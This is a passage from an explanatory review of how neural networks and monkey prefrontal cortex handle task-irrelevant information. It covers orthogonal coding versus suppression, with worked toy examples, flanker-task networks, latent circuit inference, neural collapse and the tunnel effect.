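Zeman and colleagues also used a simpler set of 32 images, in addition to the 54 described in the opening section. Half showed animals and half showed other things, with elongated and rounded examples of both. In the final layers of the four networks, correlations with human judgements were 0.29 to 0.60 for shape and 0.22 to 0.42 for category. People's judgements of the two properties were correlated at 0.48 on this set, so the researchers used partial correlations to separate them.

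These correlations between distance tables aren't enough to infer the angle between the directions for shape and category. In the toy layer with a = b = 1, the table of squared distances has a correlation of 0.5 with each of two other tables, one recording only whether s differs and the other only whether n differs. If the angle shrinks to 30°, both correlations fall to 0.21, but they would also fall if the layer encoded other properties.

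Scans of people viewing the same images showed a somewhat different pattern. Shape was most prominent in the first visual area and became less prominent further along the pathway, while category became more prominent. The decline in shape was greater for the set of 54 images, which defined shape by the outline's position on the retina, so Zeman and colleagues suggest that the later areas and layers keep a more abstract kind of shape.

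### Newer evidence

Uselis and colleagues measured orthogonality in three families of vision models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Their images varied in known properties, such as an object's shape, size, colour and position. For each value of a property, they averaged the representations of all images with that value. They then compared the directions in which these averages shifted as each property changed.

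In the trained models, the average cosine between directions for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a CLIP-type network with random weights. If each property used a single direction, cosines of 0.1 and 0.32 would give factorization scores of about 0.99 and 0.90. Training brought the directions closer to perpendicular, which agrees with Lindsey and Issa. Whether they are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be depends on the number of dimensions in the space. Ignoring sign, two random directions have an average cosine of about 0.03 in 768 dimensions but 0.11 in 50.

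Adding up one vector per property explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in the trained models, compared with 12 to 42 per cent in models with random weights. The variance was measured after adjustments that kept only the directions useful for reading the properties and stopped a few of those directions from dominating. The rest of the variance involves combinations of properties, as in the layer (s, s·n). Models that were better described by the sum also did better at cross-condition generalisation, in which probes are trained on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested on reading properties in combinations left out of training.

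Uselis and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this link. They consider linear decoders trained by gradient descent on some combinations of two-valued properties. If the decoders must work on all combinations, and must give the same probabilities whichever valid training set is used, then the representation must be a sum of contributions from each property, and changing different properties must move it in perpendicular directions.

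We can illustrate the argument by training a decoder for s on three of the toy layer's four stimuli, choosing the line that separates the two values of s by the widest margin. If u and v are perpendicular, the four stimuli form the corners of a rectangle, and the decoder finds the same line whichever stimulus we leave out. If u and v are 30° apart and s and n have equal effects, the stimuli form a slanted parallelogram. The decoder then classifies the missing stimulus correctly if its s and n have the same sign and wrongly if they have opposite signs. The full requirement is idealised, as Uselis and colleagues recognise, and a model can generalise well with some overlap.

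A study of robot control applied nearly the same formula as Lindsey and Issa to image and video generators. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, took 40 images of simulated scenes and changed the camera position, background, lighting or image noise without changing what the robot should do. For each change they calculated

q = 1 − ‖P·d‖² / ‖d‖²

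Here d is the difference between the representations of the changed and original images, and P projects onto the subspace spanned by the differences among the 40 originals. The score is the share of the change that lies outside the directions that distinguish ordinary scenes. Across nine models and four kinds of change, the score ranged from 0.42 to 0.85. The subspace has 39 dimensions, so in a layer of 2,048 dimensions a random direction would score about 0.98. The changes overlap with ordinary differences between scenes far more than random directions would.

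Comparing the image editor FLUX.2 with a version initialised from scratch, presumably with random weights, helps to isolate the effect of training. The trained model's average score was 0.80 and the other version's was 0.72. The trained model scored higher for camera, background and lighting, but marginally lower for noise. After the researchers trained each of nine models to control a robot, those with higher average scores also tended to succeed more often on altered scenes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. That correlation is strong, but the models also differ in architecture, training data and other respects.

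Other recent work finds that late layers discard more information, particularly about an object's position. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, trained networks on generated images and controlled how much each property varied. When position varied more in the training images, it became easier to decode from the middle layers of networks trained on object categories, but harder to decode from the last two layers. Lindsey and Issa's result for pose, which includes position, suggests the opposite, but their invariance score compares pose with other properties and doesn't measure how well pose can be decoded.

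Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, compared responses to images before and after small rotations, shifts and changes in size. Their equivariance score is high when a linear transformation can convert one set of responses into the other, which means the spatial information is preserved in some form. Their invariance score, unlike Lindsey and Issa's, also requires the spatial patterns to stay aligned. From early to late layers of ResNet-101, equivariance fell from 0.94 to 0.51, while invariance was low in the middle layers and recovered to only 0.14 at the output. In a vision transformer, equivariance was about the same at the end as at the start, and invariance never rose much above 0.06. Low equivariance could mean that the network discarded spatial information or re-encoded it nonlinearly, and neither score measures whether position is orthogonal to object identity.

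Lin and colleagues also found that equivariance and invariance scores can rise together. Adding rotated, shifted and resized images to a ResNet-18's training raised its final-layer equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62 and its invariance from 0.28 to 0.41. A layer can therefore respond more consistently to these changes without erasing the spatial information.

Chun and colleagues measured a model's responses before and after it learned to control a robot, so they could observe attenuation and orthogonality in the same model. FLUX.2 started with the highest average orthogonality of the nine models. After robot training, it responded less to all four kinds of irrelevant change, relative to the variation among ordinary scenes, both inside and outside the subspace for those scenes. When the camera angle changed slightly, the representations of each scene clustered tightly near the original view. With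 larger changes they spread out, but the scenes remained distinguishable. The video generator Wan2.2, which started with the lowest orthogonality, attenuated the changes less consistently, and camera position dominated its representations when the angle varied widely.

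## When a network ignores a distractor, is the distractor suppressed or kept apart?

Factorization and invariance scores describe the direction and size of an irrelevant signal, but not whether it leads the network to a wrong answer. In one task with built-in distractors, the angle between the target and distractor codes predicted errors, while the ease of decoding the distractor did not. In another, researchers have interpreted the same monkey recordings in opposite ways, and a single artificial network supports both interpretations.

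### A network for each player

Psychologists use the flanker task to study how well people ignore distractors. Participants report the direction of a central arrow (the target) and ignore the arrows around it (the flankers). The flankers point the same way as the target on congruent trials and a different way on incongruent trials. People are slower and less accurate on incongruent trials, and psychologists call these two differences congruency effects.

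Jaffe and colleagues used records from an online game that uses birds instead of arrows. The target and the flankers can each point in four directions, and the flock can take seven layouts and appear almost anywhere in the window. Flanker direction, layout and position are all irrelevant to the task. The researchers took 25,000 trials from each of 75 people, aged 23 to 87, and fitted a separate network to each person.

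Each network has six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It receives the picture and outputs four numbers, one per direction, which set the average speeds of four accumulators racing towards a threshold. The first to reach it determines the answer, and the time it takes, plus a fixed delay for perception and movement, is the response time. The speeds and starting points vary at random, so the same picture can lead to different answers. Training adjusted the network to match the player's answers and response times, including mistakes. All the networks started from the same random seed, so the differences between them come from the players' data.

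On trials not used in training, the networks reproduced much of the variation between people. The correlation between network and person was 0.91 for accuracy, 0.92 for the accuracy congruency effect and 0.77 for the response-time congruency effect. Some networks were therefore much more easily misled by flankers than others, and the researchers could look for the reason in the networks' layers.

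### Distractors across the layers

Jaffe and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations to decode the directions of the target and the distractors. They used only incongruent trials, because on congruent trials the distractors point the same way as the target, so a classifier could get the target's direction from them. Accuracy for the target rose from 27 per cent in the first layer, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, to at least 97 per cent in the fourth.

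Accuracy for flanker direction and layout was low in the early layers, highest in the middle ones and lower again towards the end. Accuracy for position kept rising until the second-to-last layer and then dropped slightly. The early rise means the network was putting the distractors into a more readable form. Networks trained only to give the correct answer showed the same rise, so imitating human mistakes doesn't explain it.

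The fall was partial, and flanker direction stayed highly readable in the late layers. The average information that a single unit carried about the flankers fell more steeply, but this does not necessarily show stronger suppression. Single-unit information about the target also fell between the fourth and sixth convolutional layers, while classifiers could still read the target almost perfectly from the whole layer. In those layers, a fall in single-unit information can simply mean that the code has spread over more units.

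The researchers also compared the subspace spanned by the target classifier's four weight vectors with the one spanned by the flanker classifier's. They measured alignment as the average cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. Alignment was high in the third convolutional layer, where both directions could be decoded with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that this layer uses the same code for target and flanker directions. In later layers the two subspaces became increasingly orthogonal.

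### What predicts the errors

Both explanations therefore fit the changes across layers, but the 75 networks make it possible to compare them as predictors of behaviour.

If networks protect the answer by suppressing the flankers, congruency effects should be larger in networks whose flankers are easier to decode. Jaffe and colleagues found no significant correlation between flanker decoding accuracy and congruency effects in any layer. Single-unit information about the flankers correlated positively with the accuracy congruency effect, but only in the third convolutional layer. By contrast, networks with more closely aligned subspaces had larger accuracy congruency effects in every layer from the fourth convolutional layer on.

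The toy layer h = a·s·u + b·n·v + noise suggests why. The flankers' interference is b·n·cos θ, so a large flanker signal does no harm when v is at 90° to u, but a smaller one can cause errors when v is close to u.

The researchers then trained 75 more networks on the same pictures to give the correct answer instead of the player's. These networks had no accuracy congruency effect, and their target and flanker subspaces were less aligned than those of the networks fitted to people in every layer from the third convolutional layer on. But flanker direction was about as easy to decode in the last two convolutional layers of both groups. The task-trained networks were still more confident on congruent trials, so the flankers had some influence on them.

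These results count against decodability as an explanation of the errors, but they are less informative about attenuation. Suppose that a is 1, the angle is 60° and the noise is 0.1. A classifier can read n almost perfectly whether b is 1 or 0.5, yet halving b cuts the interference from 0.5 to 0.25. Networks could therefore differ in attenuation but not in decoding accuracy. The classifiers were also trained on activations rescaled to give every unit the same variance, so they could not show how strongly the flankers changed the original activations, which the next layer receives. A measure of variance, such as Lindsey and Issa's invariance score, would test attenuation better.

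The evidence is also correlational, because Jaffe and colleagues did not rotate the flanker code inside a network and count the errors. In the last layer, alignment may measure nearly the same thing as the errors. The target and the flankers compete for the same four outputs, so flankers that often win must affect the activity that feeds those outputs. The correlation is more informative in the fourth convolutional layer, because several layers come after it.

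Alignment also did not correlate significantly in any layer with how much incongruent flankers slowed responses, so Jaffe and colleagues suggested that errors and slowing have partly different causes. One possible cause is a change in attention during the trial. People made more of their incongruent errors when they answered quickly, as they would if attention narrowed onto the target over time. The fitted networks showed the opposite pattern. They process each picture in a single pass, so nothing in their visual layers can change during the trial.

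### Choosing between colour and motion

Flankers are irrelevant on every trial, so a network could in principle discard them permanently. If the relevant variable changes from one trial to the next, the network can't permanently discard a variable just because it is irrelevant on the current trial.

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques on a task of this kind. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. On some trials they had to report the main direction of motion, and on others the main colour, by looking at one of two targets. The shape and colour of a mark on the screen indicated which feature to report. The strengths of the motion and colour signals varied independently. On both kinds of trial, the monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant signal and only weakly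 on the other.

The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. They used linear regression to find the pattern of activity across the population that went with each of four variables: motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice. They then adjusted the four patterns to make them perpendicular, so the right angles between the adjusted patterns are not evidence of orthogonal coding. The patterns already differed before this step, and that difference is the evidence that the variables are separable.

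Irrelevant motion moved the activity along the motion axis almost as far as relevant motion did. Strong irrelevant motion moved it further than medium-strength relevant motion, though only the relevant motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. The irrelevant signals were somewhat weaker than the relevant ones, but Mante and colleagues judged the difference too small to explain the behaviour. They concluded that both signals reach prefrontal cortex, which selects the relevant one as it accumulates evidence for a choice. The colour results from monkey F were unclear because its pattern for colour closely resembled its pattern for choice.

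To see how such selection could work, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task and analysed its activity near its resting states. There, if x is the activity's displacement from a resting state, it changes approximately according to

dx/dt = M·x

where dx/dt is the rate of change and the matrix M depends on the context. One direction, ρ, satisfies M·ρ = 0, so activity displaced along ρ stays where it is. The network stores its accumulated evidence along this direction, which the researchers call a line attractor. A second vector, λ, satisfies λᵀ·M = 0, and we can scale it so that λ·ρ = 1. Mante and colleagues call it the selection vector. While the activity settles after a brief input, λ·x stays constant and everything except the displacement along ρ dies away. An input pulse i therefore changes the stored evidence by λ·i in the end.

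For example, let ρ be (1, 0) and let a pulse of motion be (0.6, 0.8). In the motion context, λ could be (1, 0.5), which gives a final displacement of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. In the colour context, λ could be (1, −0.75), which gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The same pulse initially moves the activity 0.6 along the attractor in both contexts. As the network settles, this movement grows to 1 in the motion context and shrinks to 0 in the colour context. The trained network behaved in much the same way.

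On this account, the network keeps the irrelevant evidence apart, though not in the sense that factorization scores measure. The motion pulse overlaps with the choice direction even when motion is irrelevant, so a score that compared the two directions would wrongly predict interference. The irrelevant input does not interfere with the choice because it is perpendicular to the selection vector, whose direction changes with the context.

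### A small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reached a different conclusion with a method that looks for a small circuit within the activity of a large network. The method has three equations:

y = Q·x

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec·x + w_in·u)

z = w_out·x

In the first equation, y is the activity of all the neurons or units, and x is the activity of a few nodes. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity across the population that represents one node, and the columns are perpendicular and have length one. In the second equation, u is the task input, w_in carries it to the nodes, w_rec contains the connections among the nodes, and f is the ReLU function. The last equation computes the answer, z, from the activity of the nodes. The fitting procedure adjusts Q and all the connections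 together until the small circuit reproduces both the recorded activity and the answers as closely as possible.

Langdon and Engel first applied the method to recurrent networks of 50 units trained on the colour-or-motion task. The circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. For one network they describe in detail, the circuit explained 96 per cent of the variance in activity on test data. That network's activity was already nearly eight-dimensional, since its first eight principal components contained 97.9 per cent of the variance. The fit is still informative because the activity also had to follow from the circuit's own connections.

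Through those connections, the motion and colour nodes excited the choice nodes they supported, and each context node inhibited the sensory nodes that were irrelevant in its context. On colour trials, for example, the colour-context node inhibited both motion nodes. The large network's response to motion on those trials was accordingly small along the directions that represent the motion nodes, so the network attenuated the irrelevant evidence along them.

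A circuit can fit the activity well and still be the wrong mechanism, as Langdon and Engel recognise, so they checked it against the large network's connections. If W is the network's recurrent weight matrix, a correct circuit should satisfy

Qᵀ·W·Q ≈ w_rec

The fitting procedure never used W, yet the two sides had a correlation of 0.89.

The same relationship lets the researchers change one connection of the small circuit inside the large network. They alter the connection from node j to node i by adding a multiple of q_i·q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. They first weakened the motion-context node's inhibition of the colour nodes. As predicted from the circuit, colour then began to affect the large network's choices on motion trials. Next they weakened the excitation from the node for red to the choice that red supports. The network then made that choice less often on colour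 trials, again as predicted.

The first change weakened suppression and made the irrelevant variable interfere, which is strong evidence that suppression helps this network ignore that variable. This is a more direct test than a correlation between networks, because the researchers altered the proposed cause and saw the predicted effect.

Langdon and Engel repeated the fitting on 200 networks with different starting weights. The circuits fell into three groups, two of which had lopsided codes for the stimuli, but all three inhibited irrelevant evidence. The networks shared most of their training settings, including a penalty on large activity, which could itself encourage suppression. Langdon and Engel acknowledge that other settings might lead to other solutions.

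### The same recordings, read the other way

The monkey data had seemed to rule out this mechanism. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) had also found, in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, that prefrontal cortex represents both relevant and irrelevant sensory information. According to Langdon and Engel, both earlier analyses identified directions along which relevant and irrelevant evidence were almost equally strong. They fitted their circuit to the same recordings and found directions along which irrelevant motion and colour were significantly suppressed in both monkeys. In the fitted circuit, the context nodes again inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes.

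To find out why the results differed, they fitted a second version with w_rec set to zero, which stops its nodes from influencing one another and makes it more like a regression. The directions from this version showed much less suppression, as in the earlier analyses.

| | Monkey A | Monkey F |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the analysis | 483 | 323 |
| Fit to the activity inside the circuit's subspace (r²) | 0.88 | 0.76 |
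| Share of all variance inside that subspace | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Share of all variance inside the subspace when w_rec = 0 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

As the table shows, the full circuit's subspace contains only about a tenth of the variance, though this is more than in the version without connections. The r² values of 0.88 and 0.76 refer only to that tenth, so they are not comparable with the 0.96 from the artificial network. A large amount of irrelevant evidence could persist in the rest of the monkeys' activity without affecting the fit.

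The small circuit also has to solve the task itself, and it might need suppression to do so with only eight nodes. Langdon and Engel tested this by shuffling the neural responses across conditions and refitting the circuits. The refitted circuits could still perform the task, but their connections varied more than those fitted to the real data. The recordings therefore constrained the solution beyond what the task required. A different kind of model, without suppression, might still fit the recordings at least as well.

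Langdon and Engel could not change connections in the monkeys' brains, so they compared error trials with correct ones. If suppression keeps irrelevant evidence from affecting the choice, it should be weaker on error trials. They tested trials on which motion and colour favoured opposite choices, where mistakes most likely come from using the wrong signal. In both monkeys and both contexts, irrelevant evidence was less suppressed on error trials. This links the circuit's directions to behaviour, although activity along them could reflect the mistaken choice as well as cause it.

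### How one network supports both readings

Langdon and Engel also found both kinds of direction in an artificial network, where they could test the effects of each. They trained a linear decoder to read the strength of motion from the network's activity. Motion was as strong on colour trials as on motion trials along the decoder's axis, but it was suppressed on colour trials along the circuit's motion axis. They then pushed the network's activity along each axis by the same amount. Pushing along the circuit's axis shifted the choices on motion trials, as extra evidence for rightward motion would, while pushing along the decoder's axis had little effect.

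For example, suppose that motion, m, is either +1 or −1 and moves a network's activity along two perpendicular directions, q and k. Activity along q drives the choice, while activity along k does not affect it. When motion is relevant, it moves the activity by 1 along each direction. When colour is relevant, inhibition cuts the movement along q to 0.1 but leaves the movement along k unchanged. Activity along each direction also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

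Suppose we fit a linear regression that predicts m from the activity, using equal numbers of trials from the two contexts. Only k responds to motion in the same way in both contexts, so the regression puts nearly all its weight on k, and its axis lies within 2° of k.

| Direction | Movement when motion is relevant | Movement when motion is irrelevant | Effect on the choice signal of a push of size 1 |
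|---|---|---|---|
| q, which drives the choice | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| k, which doesn't | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regression axis | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The network keeps irrelevant motion at full strength along the regression axis but suppresses it tenfold along q, so either measurement alone would be misleading. Summed over the two directions, the variance caused by motion falls from 2 to 1.01. The network therefore suppresses about half of this variance and keeps the rest almost entirely in a direction that doesn't affect the choice.

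The regression is working correctly, because it is fitted to predict m as consistently as possible, and a signal that changes with context is less useful for that. Including q helps a fit that must also generate the network's answers, but such a fit can still miss q, so the pushes are needed to show which of the two axes affects the choice in the tested network.

The selection vector is compatible with suppression too. Langdon and Engel found the same selection-vector mechanism in their own networks, and they regard it as a local, linear description of what the inhibition does. We can see how with a chain of three signals. A motion signal m feeds a relay r, which feeds a store c that holds the evidence for a choice:

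dm/dt = −m

dr/dt = −r + g·m

dc/dt = r

A pulse that raises m by 1 eventually adds g to the store. The selection vector, with the signals in the order m, r, c, is (g, 1, 1). If inhibition stops the relay from responding to m when motion is irrelevant, g falls from 1 to 0. The selection vector is then perpendicular to the motion input, even though m responds exactly as before. The irrelevant evidence would be intact in recordings of m but absent from recordings of r. Analyzing the whole chain would reveal a selection vector that changes with context, as Mante and colleagues found in their network.

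### Facts, or a choice of subspace?

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which subspace to examine. Langdon and Engel accept that irrelevant evidence exists in prefrontal cortex, and they found it themselves using a version of their model without connections. Mante and colleagues reported that this evidence was somewhat weaker than relevant evidence. The directions that drive the answer are the right ones to examine when explaining why a distractor doesn't affect it, but any direction from which a decoder can read the distractor is enough to show that the information is still available, perhaps for another task.

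But one disagreement is empirical. Mante and colleagues inferred that weaker inputs couldn't explain the monkeys' behaviour, because the difference along the motion axis was too small. This follows only if movement along that axis reflects how much motion evidence is available to drive the choice. In the example with q and k it doesn't, because a tenfold drop along q hardly changes the position on the regression axis. The disagreement is over whether prefrontal cortex resembles that example.

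In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) tested a question closely related to Langdon and Engel's on the same data. Their work appeared two months before Langdon and Engel's article, and one of them had led the 2013 study. They fitted two kinds of linear model to the recordings. In one, the inputs stayed the same and the internal dynamics changed with the context, as in the 2013 network. In the other, the dynamics stayed the same and the inputs changed. Both kinds predicted held-out conditions about equally well, so these fits don't settle which explanation is right. A model in which neither could change did substantially worse, and letting both change brought no improvement.

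The version with changing inputs reproduced the activity patterns that the 2013 argument had used as evidence against such changes. In monkey A, its irrelevant inputs were weaker than the relevant ones by only 38 per cent for motion and 22 per cent for colour, averaged over the later part of the trial. Their directions also turned slightly between contexts, by 33° for motion and 25° for colour. These modest changes were enough to explain why the model accumulated the two signals differently.

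Small changes in an input's direction can have large effects because the dynamics respond only to certain components of the input. For instance, an input at 57° to the direction the dynamics accumulate contributes 54 per cent of its strength. If it turns another 33°, it becomes perpendicular and contributes nothing, although its total size hasn't changed. Mild attenuation and mild rotation together could therefore keep a distractor from affecting the choice without being obvious on a fixed motion axis.

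Soldado-Magraner and colleagues' results also suggest that a mechanism confirmed by perturbing an artificial network may be only part of what happens in the animal. Their best models of monkey A's activity had 16 to 18 dimensions, twice the number of nodes in Langdon and Engel's circuit. The monkey accumulated evidence in two phases, along different directions early and late in the trial, but a recurrent network trained on the task showed no sign of these phases.

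The question also arises outside choices between colour and motion. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* cites a similar case in working memory, where monkeys remember items in order. Activity for each item first enters a sensory subspace shared by all positions in the sequence, then moves into a separate subspace for that item's position. The article raises the question of whether a shared subspace rules out changes to the input itself. It doesn't in the example with q and k, where motion moves the activity equally along k in both contexts but its input to q changes.

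The monkey data lack the test that Langdon and Engel ran on their artificial network. To run it, an experimenter would have to push prefrontal activity along the regression axis and along the circuit's motion axis, and compare how far each push shifts the animal's choices.

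## What makes training favour discarding or orthogonal coding?

The penalty on large activity in Langdon and Engel's networks may be partly why they suppress irrelevant evidence. This is plausible because, in other networks, long training on one set of labels, small initial weights, noise and penalties on activity all favour discarding irrelevant information. Networks that are trained on several tasks with the same input, or that have connections that skip layers, tend to keep more of it.

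### Neural collapse

Most classifiers keep training after they label every training image correctly, because the loss is still above zero and falls further as they become more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three kinds of network through this phase on seven image datasets, training 480 models. They found four related changes in the last layer before the output, which they call neural collapse. The representations of each class clustered tightly around their average, the class mean. The class means spread as far apart as possible, with the same angle between every pair (about 96° for ten classes). The final classifier's weights lined up with the class means, and the classifier came to choose the class whose mean was nearest.

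The first change matters most here, because whatever distinguishes two images of the same class is irrelevant to the label. Papyan and colleagues measured it on the training images with

ratio = tr(Σ_W · Σ_B†) / C

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and C is the number of classes. The † marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only along the directions in which the class means differ. The ratio kept falling long after the networks had stopped misclassifying training images.

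According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), any penalty on size during training usually makes idealised models discard all variation within a class. The last-layer activations in these models can take any values, whatever the input, and variation within a class adds to the penalty without improving the answer. Practical networks reduce this variation but don't remove it.

How far they reduce it depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the ratio in the 2020 experiments was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. Most of the vision networks in the earlier sections learned from ImageNet, so their last layers may not have collapsed.

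### How the layers share the work

Within-class variation shrinks gradually over the layers. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed this in deep linear networks, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies no activation function. They used the ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. They proved that each layer multiplies this ratio by roughly ε²/n^(1/L), where n is the number of training images per class, L is the number of layers and ε is a small number.

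We can derive the factor by treating the training images as perpendicular vectors of length one. To give all n images of a class the same label, the network has to amplify their common direction by √n in total. Training divides this amplification evenly among the L layers, so each layer multiplies the variance between classes by n^(1/L). Along nearly all other directions, each layer multiplies the activity by about ε, and so the variance by about ε². With 1,000 images per class, six layers and ε = 0.3, the ratio of this variance to the variance between classes falls to 2.8 per cent of its previous value at each layer, and to about 0.00000002 of its original value after five layers.

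In the simplest case that Wang and colleagues analysed, ε is the scale of the initial weights. Training amplifies the directions that separate the classes and leaves most of the others unchanged. This attenuates within-class differences without deleting them. In the example, they shrink about 7,000-fold relative to class differences, but 32-bit numbers can still represent them.

The proof needs strong assumptions, including nearly perpendicular images and at least as many input values as images. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a nonlinear network trained on the same kind of artificial data. They also replaced the last five layers of an eight-layer ReLU network with linear ones, which compressed natural images in much the same way.

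Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derived a law in which the ratio shrinks by a constant factor per layer, without assuming properties of the trained weights, in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*. In their theory, the ratio after L layers of width N is about e^(−rL/N) times its starting value, where r depends on the data and the network. Wider layers therefore compress less, and doubling both depth and width leaves the total compression nearly unchanged. The law requires unusually symmetric inputs. In linear networks trained on sampled data, the first layers compressed more slowly than the law predicts, and later layers followed it.

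### The tunnel effect

If later layers mainly compress, a network may have the information it needs for its answer well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to predict an image's class from each layer of several networks. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the probe came within 5 per cent of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. In a 34-layer ResNet, this took until layer 20. Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

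In the VGG's tunnel, the images of each class drew closer together and the classes moved apart. The numerical rank, which counts the directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one, fell to about the number of classes. A direction below that threshold can still carry information. In the toy layer with a = 1 and b = 0.03, n causes a variance of 0.0009, which is just below the threshold. With noise of 0.01, a linear probe for n would still have an R² of 0.90.

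The compression makes the network's representations less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and trained probes on their layers to classify ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there on. In another experiment, they trained a VGG on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. With the early layers from the second stage, a new classifier for the first five classes reached 74.4 per cent accuracy when attached directly to those layers, but only 56.1 per cent when the first stage's tunnel was placed in between.

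The linear theory doesn't require this loss of accuracy, because an invertible linear layer can't lower the accuracy of the best possible linear probe. Either the tunnel's nonlinear operations merged or tangled the features, or the features became too faint for the probe to learn from.

The tunnel also doesn't seem to select detail by its relevance to particular labels. Swapping the tunnels from the two training stages changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points on either task. But a tunnel trained on fewer classes worked badly on a task with more classes. The tunnel may preserve about as many strong directions as there are classes in its training task, regardless of which directions the extractor made strong.

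*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) identifies neural collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause of the tunnel effect. Newer work finds a similar decline in probe performance on unfamiliar images in vision transformers, including large pretrained ones. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that probes on the last layers tend to do worse when the new images differ from those used in training. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that the best layer to probe moves earlier as the difference grows. A late layer may therefore look adequate on familiar images even if it has lost information that an unfamiliar task would need.

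### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

In many image networks, the intrinsic dimension of the representations rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where a point lies within a set of representations. A curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many units the layer has.

*Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) reports that dimensionality rose and fell in the same way in recordings from four visual areas of rats. The rise may occur because early stages remove strong but unhelpful variation, such as overall brightness. If brightness dominates, the responses vary almost entirely along one direction, and shrinking that direction makes the others account for a larger share of the variation. On this account, a network can increase its dimensionality by discarding a variable.

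To test the idea, Muratore and colleagues estimated how much information individual units in VGG-16 carried about simple image properties. Training greatly reduced the information about brightness in the first layer. Information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and information about edge orientation peaked in the fifth. In deep layers, both fell below their levels in a network with random weights.

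The comparison with random weights shows that training caused the change. But, as in the flanker networks, single units may carry less information only because the code has spread over more units. The fall in intrinsic dimension is also ambiguous. We would expect it if a network discarded detail, but a dimension estimated from a limited sample can miss variation much smaller than the typical distance between points.

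### Why a small variance ratio isn't deletion

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, directly tested whether collapsed representations still hold irrelevant information. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", so that whether a picture showed an airplane or a dog was irrelevant to its label. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its representations had collapsed by the usual measures.

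Each of the five clusters contained two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues used an algorithm to split each cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It identified the original ten classes in new images with over 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data, so the network had reduced the difference between airplanes and dogs without removing it.

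A network may keep the difference between classes that share a label partly because the difference helps it find the label. Airplanes and dogs have little in common, so the easiest way to recognise the pair is probably to recognise each separately. When Yang and colleagues used the official groups of CIFAR-100, whose members resemble each other, some distinctions disappeared from their plots. For example, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains. Random groups of the same classes separated much more clearly. The result also depends on the architecture, since DenseNet kept the smaller clusters too, but VGG did not.

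The ratio from the 2020 study has a further weakness, visible in the toy layer. Let s be the class, so that the class means are a·u and −a·u. The pseudo-inverse removes everything perpendicular to u, so without noise the ratio is b²·cos²θ/(2a²). Wang and colleagues use a simpler ratio, which here is b²/a².

| Layer, ignoring noise | Ratio with the pseudo-inverse | Ratio of total variances |
|---|---|---|
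| a = b = 1, perpendicular | 0 | 1 |
| a = b = 1, 30° apart | 0.375 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0.05, perpendicular | 0 | 0.0025 |
| a = 1, b = 0 (n deleted) | 0 | 0 |

The first ratio is zero whether the network keeps irrelevant detail at full strength in an orthogonal subspace, attenuates it or deletes it. The ratio can fall just because the network rotates that detail into an orthogonal subspace, so a low value doesn't establish even attenuation. The ratio of total variances does detect attenuation, but in a noisy measurement 0.0025 (attenuation) is hard to distinguish from 0 (deletion).

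Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, found signs that some deletion also happens. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units and measured the last hidden layer. A unit is silent for a class if it outputs zero for every training image in that class.

| Dataset | Ratio before training | Ratio after training | Silent units for an average class, before | Silent units, after |
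|---|---|---|---|---|
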